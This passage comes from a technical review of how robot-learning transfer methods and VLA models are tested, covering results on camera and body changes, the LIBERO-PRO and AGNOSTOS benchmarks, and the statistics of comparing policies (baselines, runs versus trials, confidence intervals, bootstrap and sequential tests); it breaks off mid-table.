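In V2V-Open, Watahiki and colleagues change both the camera and the required movement. A simulated arm closes a sliding window by going to the window's left side and moving right, and opens it by going to the right side and moving left. The proxy data contain only demonstrations of closing, 75 for each of four areas where the window can be. The target task is opening, and all 300 demonstrations of it come from the source camera.

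Opening is therefore absent from the proxy data but present elsewhere in the training data. The policy has to reproduce a movement from its training data in response to images from a camera that has filmed only closing. Even the proxy data may contain some leftward commands, because an arm that starts too far right has to move left to reach the window's left-hand side. In that case, the new element is moving left while pushing the window.

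PLP's frozen encoder and decoder have to work on a task they never trained on. The encoder has to give similar codes to the two cameras' images of the same scene, even when the gripper is in a position that occurs only in opening. The decoder has to turn latent actions into leftward pushes. The common policy can learn from feedback which latent actions produce the right commands with the source camera, but it gets no such feedback with the target camera. The decoder receives the domain label, so a latent action that produces a leftward push with the source label might produce a different command with the target label. The shared command format makes this less likely.

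The table gives the success rate on opening from the target camera, with the mean and standard deviation over nine runs.

| Method | Success on opening |
|---|---|
| PLP | 0.64 ± 0.10 |
| PLP with a discriminator and TCC | 0.43 ± 0.14 |
| PLP with TCC | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
| PLP with the BC loss and TCC only | 0.29 ± 0.19 |
| PLP with a discriminator instead of MMD | 0.10 ± 0.12 |
| GAMA | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
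| PLP with the BC loss only | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Contextual policy | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Flat BC | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| CDIL | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Full PLP scored 0.64 both here and in V2V-Reach, where the arm had to reach a ball of a new colour. Without the MMD loss, which left only the BC loss, it scored 0.50 in V2V-Reach but 0.02 here. An explicit alignment loss can therefore matter much more for one target task than for another.

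In the example runs, flat BC and the contextual policy kept making the closing motion, which moved the arm the wrong way. Flat BC had learned to open the window only from the source camera's images. The BC-only version of PLP could fail in the same way if the two cameras' images have separate codes.

The window's position had to vary, or the policy could have succeeded without using the image. Watahiki and colleagues found that a policy with no visual input succeeded about 30% of the time on a closing task confined to one of the four areas. If opening is about as easy, a score of 0.33 with the window confined to one area would be no evidence of transfer between cameras. In the target task, the window could be anywhere in the full range, so a blind policy that aims at one area and fails in the other three would succeed in about 8% of trials (30% ÷ 4). GAMA's score of 0.07 is no better than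 this, but PLP's 0.64 is far higher. All the opening demonstrations also have the same task label, so the policy has to get the window's position from the image.

V2V-Open uses the same arm in both domains, so the source demonstrations already contain the commands that the target robot should output. Finding the right commands is harder with a new body, because nobody has demonstrated the movement with that robot's joints.

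### Detours in a maze

In P2P-OOD, the source demonstrations take a detour through the larger relabelled maze, while the proxy data contain only shortest routes. These routes probably cover most of the maze, so the detour mainly requires familiar movements in a new order. Some corridors may still appear in only one direction, as in the ring of four rooms. Counting the passes through each corridor in each direction would show whether any do.

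PLP with TCC succeeded in 0.60 ± 0.46 of trials, PLP without TCC in 0.42 ± 0.47, GAMA in 0.31 ± 0.38 and CDIL in 0.23 ± 0.37. If scores between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their standard deviation can be at most about √(m(1 − m)), which it reaches only when every score is 0 or 1. For PLP without TCC this limit is 0.49, close to the actual 0.47. Most training runs must therefore have learned the detour almost perfectly or hardly at all, so the averages do not describe a typical run, and nine such runs are too few to rank these methods. The maze experiments used goals in three different areas, so some detours may be harder than others. Separate results for each goal would show whether this explains the split.

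Flat BC and the contextual policy never completed the detour. The contextual policy receives a demonstration of the detour, but its training did little to make it follow the demonstrated path. In the proxy data, the start and goal largely determine the route, so the policy could learn to use only the goal from a demonstration and ignore the path.

In P2A-OOD, Ant has to take the point robot's detour, and no method completed the task. Ant does not need a new gait, because its proxy demonstrations come from a controller that can walk in all four directions. PLP with TCC had some success with the new body and the detour separately. In the larger maze, it scored 0.84 with the relabelled point robot, 0.70 with Ant and 0.60 with the detour. If the new body and the detour lowered success independently, the combined score would be about 0.84 × (0.70/0.84) × (0.60/0.84), or 0.50. The actual score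 was zero, which suggests that each difficulty makes the other worse.

But a score of zero for every method is hard to interpret, because a detour takes longer to walk and Ant might run out of time or fall over even with a perfect correspondence. The experimenter could check this by steering the original walking controller along the detour. Recording how far Ant follows the route would also help, since a policy that makes one wrong turn near the end currently scores the same as one that never moves.

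### From reaching to pushing and writing

Kim and colleagues ran earlier tests of this kind on a two-link arm, with only reaching tasks as proxies. In both D-R2P and E-R2P, the target task is to push a block to a goal. The source domain in D-R2P has the same arm with random noise in its dynamics, while the one in E-R2P has a three-link arm. The state includes the goal's position, which is where the arm's tip should go in reaching and where the block should go in pushing. GAMA's state map doesn't change the goal position, so the correspondence doesn't have to handle its new meaning, which the source policy learns from the pushing demonstrations.

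Pushing a block is mostly a new sequence of reaching movements, in which the arm goes behind the block and then moves towards the goal. But the contact is new, because the same joint forces move the arm less when it is pushing a block, and GAMA learned its maps from demonstrations that had no block.

In V-R2W, the target task is to trace letters as fast as possible, and the source domain rotates the view by 180 degrees, so the point (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1). When the arm reaches one corner of a letter, the goal entries change to the position of the next corner. Writing is therefore a series of reaches, except that the arm must not slow down at the corners. Reaching demonstrations that end at rest contain few or no states where the tip is close to its goal and still moving fast, so this task combines a new order with new states and actions.

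GAMA transferred to these target tasks without practice and, as in E-R2R, clearly outperformed the pretrained policy. Third-person imitation learning, an older method that uses practice in the target domain, succeeded at reaching with a 30-degree change of view but failed at writing with a 180-degree change. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger change of view, but the task also changed, so we cannot tell which change was responsible. Testing both tasks with both changes of view would separate the two causes.

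### Whether VLA models replay memorised movements

Tests of VLA models usually use only one robot and one camera arrangement. The experimenter trains the model on some tasks, then changes them so that repeating a recorded movement no longer works. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *LIBERO-PRO*, because the standard LIBERO benchmark uses the same tasks for training and testing, with only tiny differences in where the objects start. They change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, one at a time.

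These changes are not equally informative. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that new appearances and new wording do not require new trajectories, whereas *APT* (2026) notes that copying training trajectories fails when objects swap places or the instruction names a different object. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) therefore average the two kinds of change separately in *RageVLA*. The last row shows RageVLA, their own small policy.

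| Policy | New appearance or wording | New positions or task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| π0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| π0.5 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| RageVLA | 0.83 | 0.55 |

OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO but solved none of the tests with new positions or tasks, so a policy's overall average can be well above zero even when it completely fails to adapt.

Zhou and colleagues also describe individual failures. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with random letters. It could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction combined both tasks. They conclude that current models depend heavily on memorised movements.

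The instruction probably matters more than the random-letters example suggests. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) replaced every instruction with blanks on the same group of LIBERO tasks, and π0's success rate fell from 98% to 28%, which would not have happened if the policy ignored instructions.

LIBERO-PRO's task scores also depend on which instruction the software gives the policy. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the file name, which does not change when the task does. Common test scripts therefore give the policy the old instruction and check whether it achieves the new goal. In an independent re-evaluation that they cite, π0.5 scored 0.04 on changed tasks with the old instructions and 0.26 with the correct ones. Experimenters should log the exact text that the policy receives, since a policy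 that does the old task when given the old instruction is working correctly.

LIBERO-PRO can also move the target object by a set distance. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 and RageVLA on ten tasks, with 200 trials at each distance. The table shows displacement along one axis of the tabletop.

| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 14 cm | 0.60 | 0.88 |
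| 21 cm | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 28 cm | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.45 |

At 35 cm, the object was beyond the arm's reach in half the tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the trials that were possible, and π0.5 succeeded in none.

π0.5 can evidently adjust its movements rather than only replay recorded paths, though it does this less well as the distance grows. It succeeded in 60% of trials with an object 14 cm away, which a gripper on a fixed path would miss. Pure replay better describes OpenVLA and π0, which scored 0.00 in nearly all the tests where objects swapped places or the task changed.

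RageVLA receives a list of objects and their positions along with a summary of the camera images. To check that it computes its movements from object positions, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list another object's position and left the images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 0.965 to 0.215. Replaying a memorised path would work best in those layouts, so the fall is strong evidence that RageVLA was not doing this. Experimenters can use the same check on any policy with a separate position input.

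RageVLA's results are not evidence that it can make new kinds of movement. Singh and Kanjilal generated its training data by cutting human demonstrations into segments, such as a grasp or a placement, and attaching each segment to an object in a new position. Let T_e be the gripper's recorded pose, T_o the object's original pose and T̃_o its new pose. The gripper's new pose is

T̃_e = T̃_o T_o⁻¹ T_e,

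which keeps the gripper's movement relative to the object exactly as a person demonstrated it. Most of the generated layouts place objects anywhere within the arm's reach. An object displaced by 28 cm is therefore outside the original LIBERO data, on which π0.5 was fine-tuned, but inside the range of RageVLA's own training data. The comparison shows that varied training positions, together with the position input, make a policy much more adaptable. It does not separate the contributions of the two.

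### Extrapolation or recombination

Many of these tests measure whether a policy can recombine movements it has already learned, although researchers often describe them as measuring extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues build their changed tasks from components of the training tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) likewise describes LIBERO-PRO's new tasks as goals that combine elements in ways absent from training.

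The best evidence for the recombination reading comes from a benchmark that Li calls libero-ood. It has 20 tasks whose grasping and placing locations both appear in training, but never in the same demonstration. For example, the training tasks include putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting the bowl on a cabinet, and the new task is to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of trials. Three other VLA models scored below 21%, though they succeeded about 95% of the time on the standard tasks.

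Li then raised π0's score to 83% without any further training. Li first ran the model on 20 demonstrations of each training task and averaged its internal activations at the positions of the instruction's words. This gives one set of numbers per task, which Li calls a text latent. Let L₁ be the text latent for the cream cheese task, L₂ the one for the cabinet task, and h the model's activations during the new task. At step i, Li's method replaces h with

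h + (1 − 2α)(L₁ − L₂), where α = i/λ,

and α stays at 1 after step λ. At the start this adds L₁ − L₂, which pushes the model towards the first task. The added term shrinks to zero halfway through and then changes sign, which pushes the model towards the second task.

Since the model's weights did not change, π0 must already have been able to make nearly all the required movements. It scored 9% mainly because it failed to combine them. But Li chose the two training tasks to blend and set the speed of the switch, with a special setting for one task, so the 83% does not measure what π0 can do alone. Li also found that VLA models tend to go to where the named object stood in training, even after it has moved. They may therefore be recombining trips to familiar places more than skills such as "pick up the cream cheese".

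Systems that explicitly sequence known skills can do well on such tests. Singh and Kanjilal report that ASPIRE, which uses a language model to write and debug a robot program for each task, comes close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes when run with its strongest language model. ASPIRE's scores are not directly comparable with those of VLA models because it gets practice layouts and more detailed sensor data, but they suggest that choosing and ordering the movements is a large part of the difficulty.

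The AGNOSTOS benchmark comes closer to testing extrapolation. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025), policies train on 18 simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and then attempt 23 others. The 13 Level 1 tasks share some objects or types of motion with the training tasks, while the 10 Level 2 tasks share neither. On Level 1, π0 averaged 21.7%. X-ICM, the paper's own method, gives a language model written descriptions of 18 relevant training demonstrations and has it output gripper poses for the new task. With its larger language model, X-ICM averaged about 38% on Level 1 and 20% on Level 2. It was given the objects' true positions from the simulator.

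We would expect the lower score on Level 2 if new motions are harder, but the levels are based on the types of object and action, without comparing the movements themselves. The RVT policy's average success rate on the ten Level 2 tasks was 11.3%, but it succeeded in 89.3% of trials on one task involving a USB device and averaged 2.7% on the other nine. The USB task may need a movement much like one in the training data, even though its category is new.

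Whether a movement counts as new also depends on the length of the segments being compared. In steps of a fraction of a second, almost any path is a recombination of small moves left, right, up and down. If whole demonstrations are compared, even a slightly different goal requires a new movement. An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by cutting the reference runs into segments of several lengths, such as 0.1, 1 and 5 seconds, and reporting what share of segments at each length has a close match in the training data. A task tests recombination if most of its one-second segments have a match but few of its five-second segments do, and extrapolation if even the short segments have none.

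By this measure, V2V-Open could test extrapolation beyond the proxy data, but not beyond all the training data, because the source demonstrations contain the whole opening movement. The same is true of any zero-shot test on the two-by-two grid in which both domains use the same commands. Removing the source demonstrations would not be enough to fix this, because the policy would then need another description of the task, such as an instruction or a picture of the open window. Changing the robot's body is a better way to test for new movements, provided the experimenter confirms that the target robot's own data contain no similar joint movements.

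## Baselines, controls and statistics

A transfer score is hard to interpret without other policies' scores to compare it with. Suppose the new kitchen arm puts the cup on the shelf in 60% of trials. That is a good result if a policy trained on the new arm's own shelf demonstrations succeeds in 65%, but a poor one if a policy without a camera succeeds in 55%. The table lists the most useful comparison policies and what it would mean if each did about as well as the full transfer method.

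| Comparison policy | Meaning of a similar score |
|---|---|
| Trained on target-domain demonstrations of the target task (ceiling) | Transfer has cost little |
| Random or blind (floor) | The task does not require the skill under test |
| Source policy, run unchanged | The domains are too alike |
| Full method without the adaptation phase | The target task is too close to the proxy tasks |
| Flat BC | An ordinary network is enough |
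| Full method with one loss removed | That loss is unnecessary here |
| Full method with shuffled pairs | The method does not use the pairing |

### The ceiling and the floor

Kim and colleagues' ceiling, Self-Demo, clones demonstrations of the target task from the target domain, which a zero-shot method has to do without. It should get as many demonstrations as the transfer method gets from the source domain. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the performance lost in transfer with the effect of having more data. Watahiki and colleagues report no ceiling, so PLP's score of 0.64 on opening a window could be close to the best that cloning can do with 300 demonstrations, or far below it.

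This kind of ceiling applies only to methods that learn from demonstrations without practice, and other methods can exceed it. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a method called SAIL beat Self-Demo, but SAIL used the target domain's simulator and Self-Demo did not.

A policy that acts at random almost never lifts a block, so beating it proves little. A blind policy, which has the same training but no images, is a more demanding baseline. The images should be removed from both training and testing, as in the wrist-camera tests. In tests without a camera, replaying recorded proxy demonstrations on the target robot can serve the same purpose.

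The share of the possible improvement that a method achieved is (s − f)/(c − f), where s is its score, f is the floor and c is the ceiling. A score of 60% with a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 70% gives 0.8. This share makes results on different robots easier to compare, but it is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. If they are 20% and 30%, an error of five percentage points in s changes the share by 0.5.

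### Removing one part at a time

The pretrained policy of Kim and colleagues skips the adaptation phase, but it can still attempt a new reaching goal because the state includes the goal. PLP instead identifies the task with a one-hot label, a list of zeros with a single 1. Before adaptation, the network has not been trained on the target task's entry, so its response to that entry is arbitrary. A fairer comparison would run the unadapted policy with each proxy task's label and report the best result.

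The effect of removing a loss can depend on which other losses remain. The table shows PLP's average success on three tests with each combination of its two optional losses.

| Test | BC only | BC + MMD | BC + TCC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled point robot, larger maze | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Point robot to Ant, larger maze | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Opening a window, new camera | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

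In the relabelled maze, MMD adds 0.45 without TCC but only 0.12 with it. An experimenter who removed MMD from the version with all three losses might conclude that it hardly matters, while one who removed it from the version with only BC and MMD would find it essential. The two losses probably have overlapping effects. In the window test, TCC helps without MMD but hurts with it. With two optional losses, it is worth running all four combinations.

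Flat BC scored 0.17 on the Ant test. PLP beat it by 0.53, and still beat it by 0.35 when trained with the BC loss alone. The three-part design and the freezing therefore seem to matter more for this test than either alignment loss.

### Shuffled pairs

A shuffled-pair control keeps the training data and the loss but matches the wrong items. In Huang and colleagues' tests of π0.5, training with wrong pairs gave much worse results than training without the penalty when the camera moved. Success also fell with the camera in its usual place, from 94.2% to 50.8%.

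Wrong pairs actively harm the policy, as a simple example shows. Suppose the correct action is +1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, and the policy gets it right from both cameras. With correct pairs, the squared difference between the two outputs is 0. With random pairs, the outputs differ by 2 half the time, so the average penalty is ½ × 2² = 2. The policy can only bring this to zero by outputting the same action in every state. Huang and colleagues give the general rule that shuffling the pairs adds twice the covariance between the two cameras' outputs, summed over their components, to the average penalty.

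The collapse shows that correct pairing matters, but its size exaggerates how much correct pairs help. Compared with the matched control, the benefit is 7.4 points with moved cameras.

Methods that learn from unpaired demonstrations have no pairs to shuffle, so an experimenter can instead assign a random task label to each demonstration in one domain. Consistently swapping two labels would be a poor control, because a wrong correspondence might fit the swapped labels perfectly, as it does in the mislabelled corridor.

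### Alignment complexity and adaptation complexity

Finding out how much data a method needs requires scores at several dataset sizes. Kim and colleagues measure alignment complexity by varying the number of proxy tasks while supplying plenty of source demonstrations of the target task, and adaptation complexity by varying the number of source demonstrations while supplying plenty of proxy tasks. If both were scarce, a shortage of one could look like a need for more of the other.

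In most of the arm tests, GAMA's adaptation complexity was close to Self-Demo's, so a translated source demonstration was about as useful as a real one from the target arm. Few transfer results are this favourable, though this one comes from a simulated two-link arm and averages only five runs.

Measuring alignment complexity requires its own baseline, because each extra proxy task also gives the method more demonstrations of the target robot moving, and even a policy that learns no correspondence might improve. Kim and colleagues therefore plotted their pretrained policy beside GAMA at each number of proxy tasks. The gap between the two curves is better evidence of transfer than an increase in either curve.

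Both measures also depend on how one defines success and counts tasks. Watahiki and colleagues, for example, plot the number of proxy goals, which is a quarter of the number of proxy tasks. PLP's success with Ant levelled off below perfect transfer, so no number of tasks would meet a strict enough threshold. Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a threshold.

### Why a high alignment score need not mean success

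For Ant, the robot arms and the camera tests, Watahiki and colleagues use a looser alignment score than in the relabelled mazes. They sample 2,000 states and measure how often corresponding states are among the closest 5% of all pairs. Random codes would score 5%. Two states correspond if the robots are at the same position in the maze or their end-effectors are at the same position in space.

A method can score well on this measure and still fail at the task. The definition for Ant includes only its position, so the codes can be well aligned by this definition even if they lose the leg positions that the decoder needs for walking. The score also tests only the encoder, so it does not detect faults in the common policy or the action decoder. On average, about 100 of the 2,000 states count as close to any given state, and in a maze some of these may be on the other side of a wall.

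Averaging over places can also hide how often the robot fails to complete a route. Suppose a route passes through 20 places, the codes are good enough at 95% of places, and one bad place stops the robot. If errors are independent, the robot completes the route only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If the errors instead concentrate at a narrow doorway that every route uses, the success rate could be close to zero.

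The source of the sampled states also matters. In the window test, Watahiki and colleagues rightly scored states from closing and opening separately, because the encoder was trained on closing and good alignment there may not extend to opening. An alignment score is most useful for finding the cause of a failure. If both alignment and success are poor, the correspondence is a likely cause. If success is poor despite good alignment on the target task's own states, the policy and decoder are the first things to check.

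### Nine runs per method

In the maze detour, PLP with TCC scored 0.60 ± 0.46 and GAMA scored 0.31 ± 0.38, each over nine training runs. Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, without assuming that both methods vary equally:

t = (0.60 − 0.31) / √(0.46²/9 + 0.38²/9) = 0.29/0.199 ≈ 1.46.

With about 15 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value between 0.16 and 0.17. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in six. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to 0.71, so GAMA might be slightly better or PLP much better.

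On the window test, PLP scored 0.64 ± 0.10 and GAMA 0.07 ± 0.01, which gives t ≈ 17 and a p-value below one in a million. This result is more certain than the other comparison, which also had nine runs per method, because the gap is larger and the spread is much smaller.

The large spread in the detour test means that most runs succeeded either almost always or almost never. For example, five runs that always succeed, three that never do and one that succeeds in 40% of trials would have an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.46, with no run close to the average. A t-test is only approximate for such data. A permutation test, which reshuffles the runs between the two methods, would be safer, but it requires each run's score, so papers should publish these scores.

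### Runs and trials

All 100 trials in a run share one trained network, so they are not independent tests of the method. If that network never learned the detour, the 99 trials after the first add almost no information about the method. Treating each method's nine runs as 900 independent trials ignores this. PLP would have about 540 successes and GAMA 279, and a standard test on these counts gives z ≈ 12, which makes the same data look like overwhelming evidence.

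The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, express this as an equation. The team, from Toyota Research Institute, studied policies pretrained on hundreds of tasks, and *Science Robotics* published the study in 2026. For a dataset D and network weights w,

p(success | D) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | D) dw.

More trials give a better estimate of p(success | w), the success rate of one network with trained weights w, but measuring how much w varies requires more training runs. The team acknowledge that their intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of trials, not the variation between training runs, because repeating the training of large models is very expensive. Trials are the right unit of analysis for someone who will deploy one particular trained network, but the unit should be the training run when claiming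 that one method is better than another.

With the spreads in the detour test, an experimenter would need about 34 runs per method to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is 0.29. This would be feasible, since Watahiki and colleagues report that training in the mazes took about an hour on one GPU. Doubling the number of runs and cutting the trials per run from 100 to 50 would also make the comparison more precise, because nearly all of the variation is between runs.

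### Whether runs that share a goal are independent

The maze experiments used three goals from different areas. If each method's nine runs were split evenly among the goals, the three runs for each goal share whatever makes it easy or hard. If ρ is the correlation between runs with the same goal, the effective number of independent runs is 9/(1 + 2ρ), which is 4.5 for ρ = 0.5 and 3 for ρ = 1. With three effective runs per method, the detour comparison gives t ≈ 0.84 and a p-value of about 0.45.

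Shared goals can also make a comparison more precise. If both methods had the same three goals, the experimenter can compare them goal by goal, which keeps differences in difficulty between goals from affecting the comparison. This is enough for a claim about those three detours, but the sample size for a claim about detours in general is still three, however many times the experimenter retrains on each.

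### Whether the baseline had a fair chance

GAMA transferred successfully in Kim and colleagues' arm tests but scored 0.01 ± 0.03 when Watahiki and colleagues tested it on transfer from the point robot to Ant in the small maze. Watahiki and colleagues reimplemented GAMA from its paper and official code, following the paper where the two disagreed. A bug is unlikely to fully explain the low score, since the same reimplementation scored 0.71 in the small relabelled maze.

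The missing state input to GAMA's action map partly explains PLP's lead. With that input, GAMA scored 0.31 ± 0.24, against 0.50 ± 0.41 for PLP with TCC. The t-statistic for the gap falls from 3.6 to 1.2 and the p-value rises from about 0.007 to 0.25, so the gap is no longer distinguishable from chance. In the larger maze, GAMA reached only 0.11 ± 0.07 with the extra input and PLP scored 0.70 ± 0.17, so PLP's lead there (t ≈ 9.6) must have another cause.

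Methods can receive unequal tuning as well as unequal inputs. Watahiki and colleagues tried a range of values for GAMA's learning rate and adversarial weight and report one value for each. For PLP, they report separate learning rates, batch sizes and data mixtures for different groups of tests. Using separate settings may be reasonable, but it gives PLP more chances to fit each test. The TRI LBM Team found that choices such as how to rescale the data often mattered more than the architecture or algorithm, so a baseline also needs the same data processing as the method it is compared with.

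A reimplemented baseline should first reproduce a result from its original paper. It should get the same inputs and the same number of tuning attempts as the new method. The experimenter should tune on a different target task from the one used in the test, so that the test stays zero-shot.

### Intervals for counts of successes

Real-robot studies often have one trained policy per method and few trials. The usual formula for a confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly here. For 0 successes in 10 trials it gives exactly 0 ± 0, as though the robot could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p the observed success rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, it is

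[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Huang and colleagues describe one result of the π0.5 study as especially informative. From the highest new camera position, the policy with the cross-view penalty took headphones off a stand in 4 of 10 trials, and the control did so in none. The Wilson intervals are 17 to 69% and 0 to 28%, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.087. The totals over all tasks and new positions are much stronger evidence that the penalty helps, with 67 successes in 90 trials for the policy with the penalty and 48 in 90 for the control.

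Comparing intervals by eye can mislead, as the TRI LBM Team point out. Suppose two policies succeed in 25 and 35 of 50 trials. Their Wilson intervals, 37 to 63% and 56 to 81%, overlap, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04. The test is the right way to compare the policies because it measures the evidence for a difference directly.

Small samples can detect only large differences. When success rates are around 50%, the smallest true difference that can be detected with 80% probability is about 63 percentage points with 10 trials per policy, 28 with 50 trials and 14 with 200. One team used 50 trials per task on real robots and usually 200 in simulation, and aimed for tasks with success near 50% so that differences in either direction would show. The team warns of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

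### The paired bootstrap

When two policies attempt the same tasks, the experimenter should compare them task by task. Suppose one policy succeeds in 9, 7, 3 and 1 of 10 trials on four tasks, and another succeeds in 10, 8, 4 and 2. The two sets of scores overlap heavily because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, but the second policy succeeds in one more trial on every task.

The paired bootstrap starts with the difference between the two policies on each task, keeping all trials of a task together. It then draws as many tasks as were tested, at random and with repeats allowed, and averages their differences. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Huang and colleagues did this 100,000 times with the 1,599 LIBERO-Plus camera tasks and put the penalty's average gain with π0.5 between 6.5 and 8.3 points.

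Resampling tasks does not account for variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues note in their SCVC study that, in small groups of tasks, success varied more between trained networks than the paired interval indicates, which makes a second seed valuable. They trained three π0.5 networks per method, and every network trained with the penalty beat every one trained without it. Even so, a permutation test comparing three runs with three cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. A t-test gives a far smaller p-value but assumes the run results are roughly normally distributed.

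### When to stop testing

Robot trials are slow, so experimenters like to check the results as they come in and stop when the difference becomes significant. With an ordinary test, checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

Sequential tests let evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one called STEP, which lets the evaluator stop early when the difference is large and continue when it is small, while keeping a guaranteed limit on false positives. The TRI LBM Team also used a sequential test, comparing paired successes and failures until the test reached a decision or the trials ran out. This test kept the chance of declaring a difference where none existed at or below 5%.

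These tests normally compare two trained policies. In the detour test, where most runs seem to either learn the route or fail completely, an experimenter could set a passing score in advance and count each training run as one success or failure. The experimenter could then use a sequential test to decide when to stop training new networks.

### Choosing comparisons in advance

The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of comparisons, reaching 46% for 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level. Naming a few main comparisons before testing limits this risk. In the SCVC study, Huang and colleagues did this with two of their 12 groups of camera tasks.

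Another safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. The TRI LBM Team applied it when comparing several policies on one task. The main results of Watahiki and colleagues include six methods, which make 15 pairs. Testing every pair with an allowed error rate of 0.05 would require a p-value below about 0.0033 for each test.

Choosing between versions of a method is a less obvious form of multiple testing. Across the eight main tests on which at least one method succeeded, PLP averaged 0.60 without TCC and 0.62 with it. Taking the better version for each test gives 0.68. Watahiki and colleagues report both versions in full, but a summary that quotes only the best scores would overstate what a user could expect, because a user with no target-task data from the new robot cannot know which version to pick.

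### The best of several checkpoints

Testing several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and reporting the highest score tends to overstate the success rate. If three checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested in 100 independent trials each, the standard error of each score is 5 points. The highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true rate, so the reported result would be about 54%. With 10 trials per checkpoint the bias grows to about 13 points, and with ten checkpoints and 100 trials each it is about 8 points.

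Sridhar and colleagues report the highest score among three checkpoints on RoboCasa-X, with 100 trials per checkpoint. The bias there may be smaller than in this example, because all checkpoints were tested on the same scenes and their scores probably rise and fall together. The bias also partly cancels when the best checkpoint is reported for every method, unless one method has more checkpoints or more variable scores.

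In the SCVC study, Huang and colleagues avoided selecting checkpoints by their test results by using only the final checkpoint of each run. Experimenters who have to choose a checkpoint can instead use performance on the target task in the source domain or on held-out proxy tasks in the target domain.

### Fair trials on a real robot

During real-robot trials, lighting changes over the day, parts wear, and the person resetting the scene may unintentionally favour one policy. The TRI LBM Team therefore grouped trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement once, in random order, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. To recreate the arrangement, the evaluator matched the live camera image to an overlaid stored picture.

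People also make scoring errors. A second group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. Errors at that rate matter when success rates differ by two percentage points, but hardly affect a 30-point gap.

The team also scored progress by counting the milestones a robot completed, which helps when every policy fails, as on Ant's detour. *Data from* (2026), the study's accompanying dataset, gives individual trial outcomes, so other researchers can run their own tests.

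### A checklist for a reported result

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticises studies that give a success rate with little about the conditions, the number of trials or the ways in which the robot failed. A report on a transfer test should include:

- the number of training runs, trials per run and distinct target goals, with the score of every run;
- a ceiling from target-domain demonstrations, and a blind or replay floor;
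- success on the target task in the source domain;
- the inputs, data and tuning attempts that each method received;
- results with each loss removed, and with shuffled pairs or labels where the method uses them;
- the rule for choosing checkpoints and for stopping the trials;
- the main comparison, chosen before testing, with an interval for the difference;
- what the robot did when it failed.

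## Testing large pretrained robot policies

The tests so far require the experimenter to know what each policy was trained on, but with a large pretrained policy the experimenter often doesn't know. Suppose someone downloads a VLA model, fine-tunes it on the old kitchen arm's shelf demonstrations, and finds that the new arm can put the cup on the shelf. The pretraining data may include another laboratory's recordings of the same new arm putting mugs into a cupboard. If so, the cell of the two-by-two grid that should be empty already contained data, and the policy may have succeeded without transferring anything from the old arm.

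Partial overlap between the training data and the test also makes the test easier. Recordings of the new arm doing other tasks act as extra proxy demonstrations, and recordings of a third arm filling a shelf act as a second source domain.

### Finding out which cells are full

The tester first audits the training mixture by listing the robots, grippers, command formats, camera positions and tasks in each dataset, then looks for the target task on the target robot. Laboratories can label the same task differently, such as "put the cup on the shelf" and "tidy the mug away", so the tester should search for similar images and movements as well as task labels.

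The audit should include videos without recorded robot actions, because a policy can learn a good deal about a task from them. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, a policy built on a video-generating model. Ten to twenty minutes of video from people or other robots improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms.

Outsiders can rarely audit a policy's training data fully, because many developers keep it private. But they can test the policy on the new arm before training it on any shelf demonstrations. If it already succeeds, it did not learn the task from the old arm's demonstrations. They can also add an arbitrary rule to those demonstrations, such as putting cups with a blue dot on the left. A policy that then follows the rule on the new arm must have learned it from the old arm's demonstrations, though it may have already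 known the movements.

The next step is to hold out the combination of task and robot. Removing the shelf task from every robot's data would leave nothing to transfer, while removing the new arm entirely would test a wholly unfamiliar body, as OmniAct's held-out arms do. To measure transfer between robots, a developer could pretrain three versions of the model. The success rates here are made up:

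| Pretraining data | Success on the new arm's shelf task |
|---|---|
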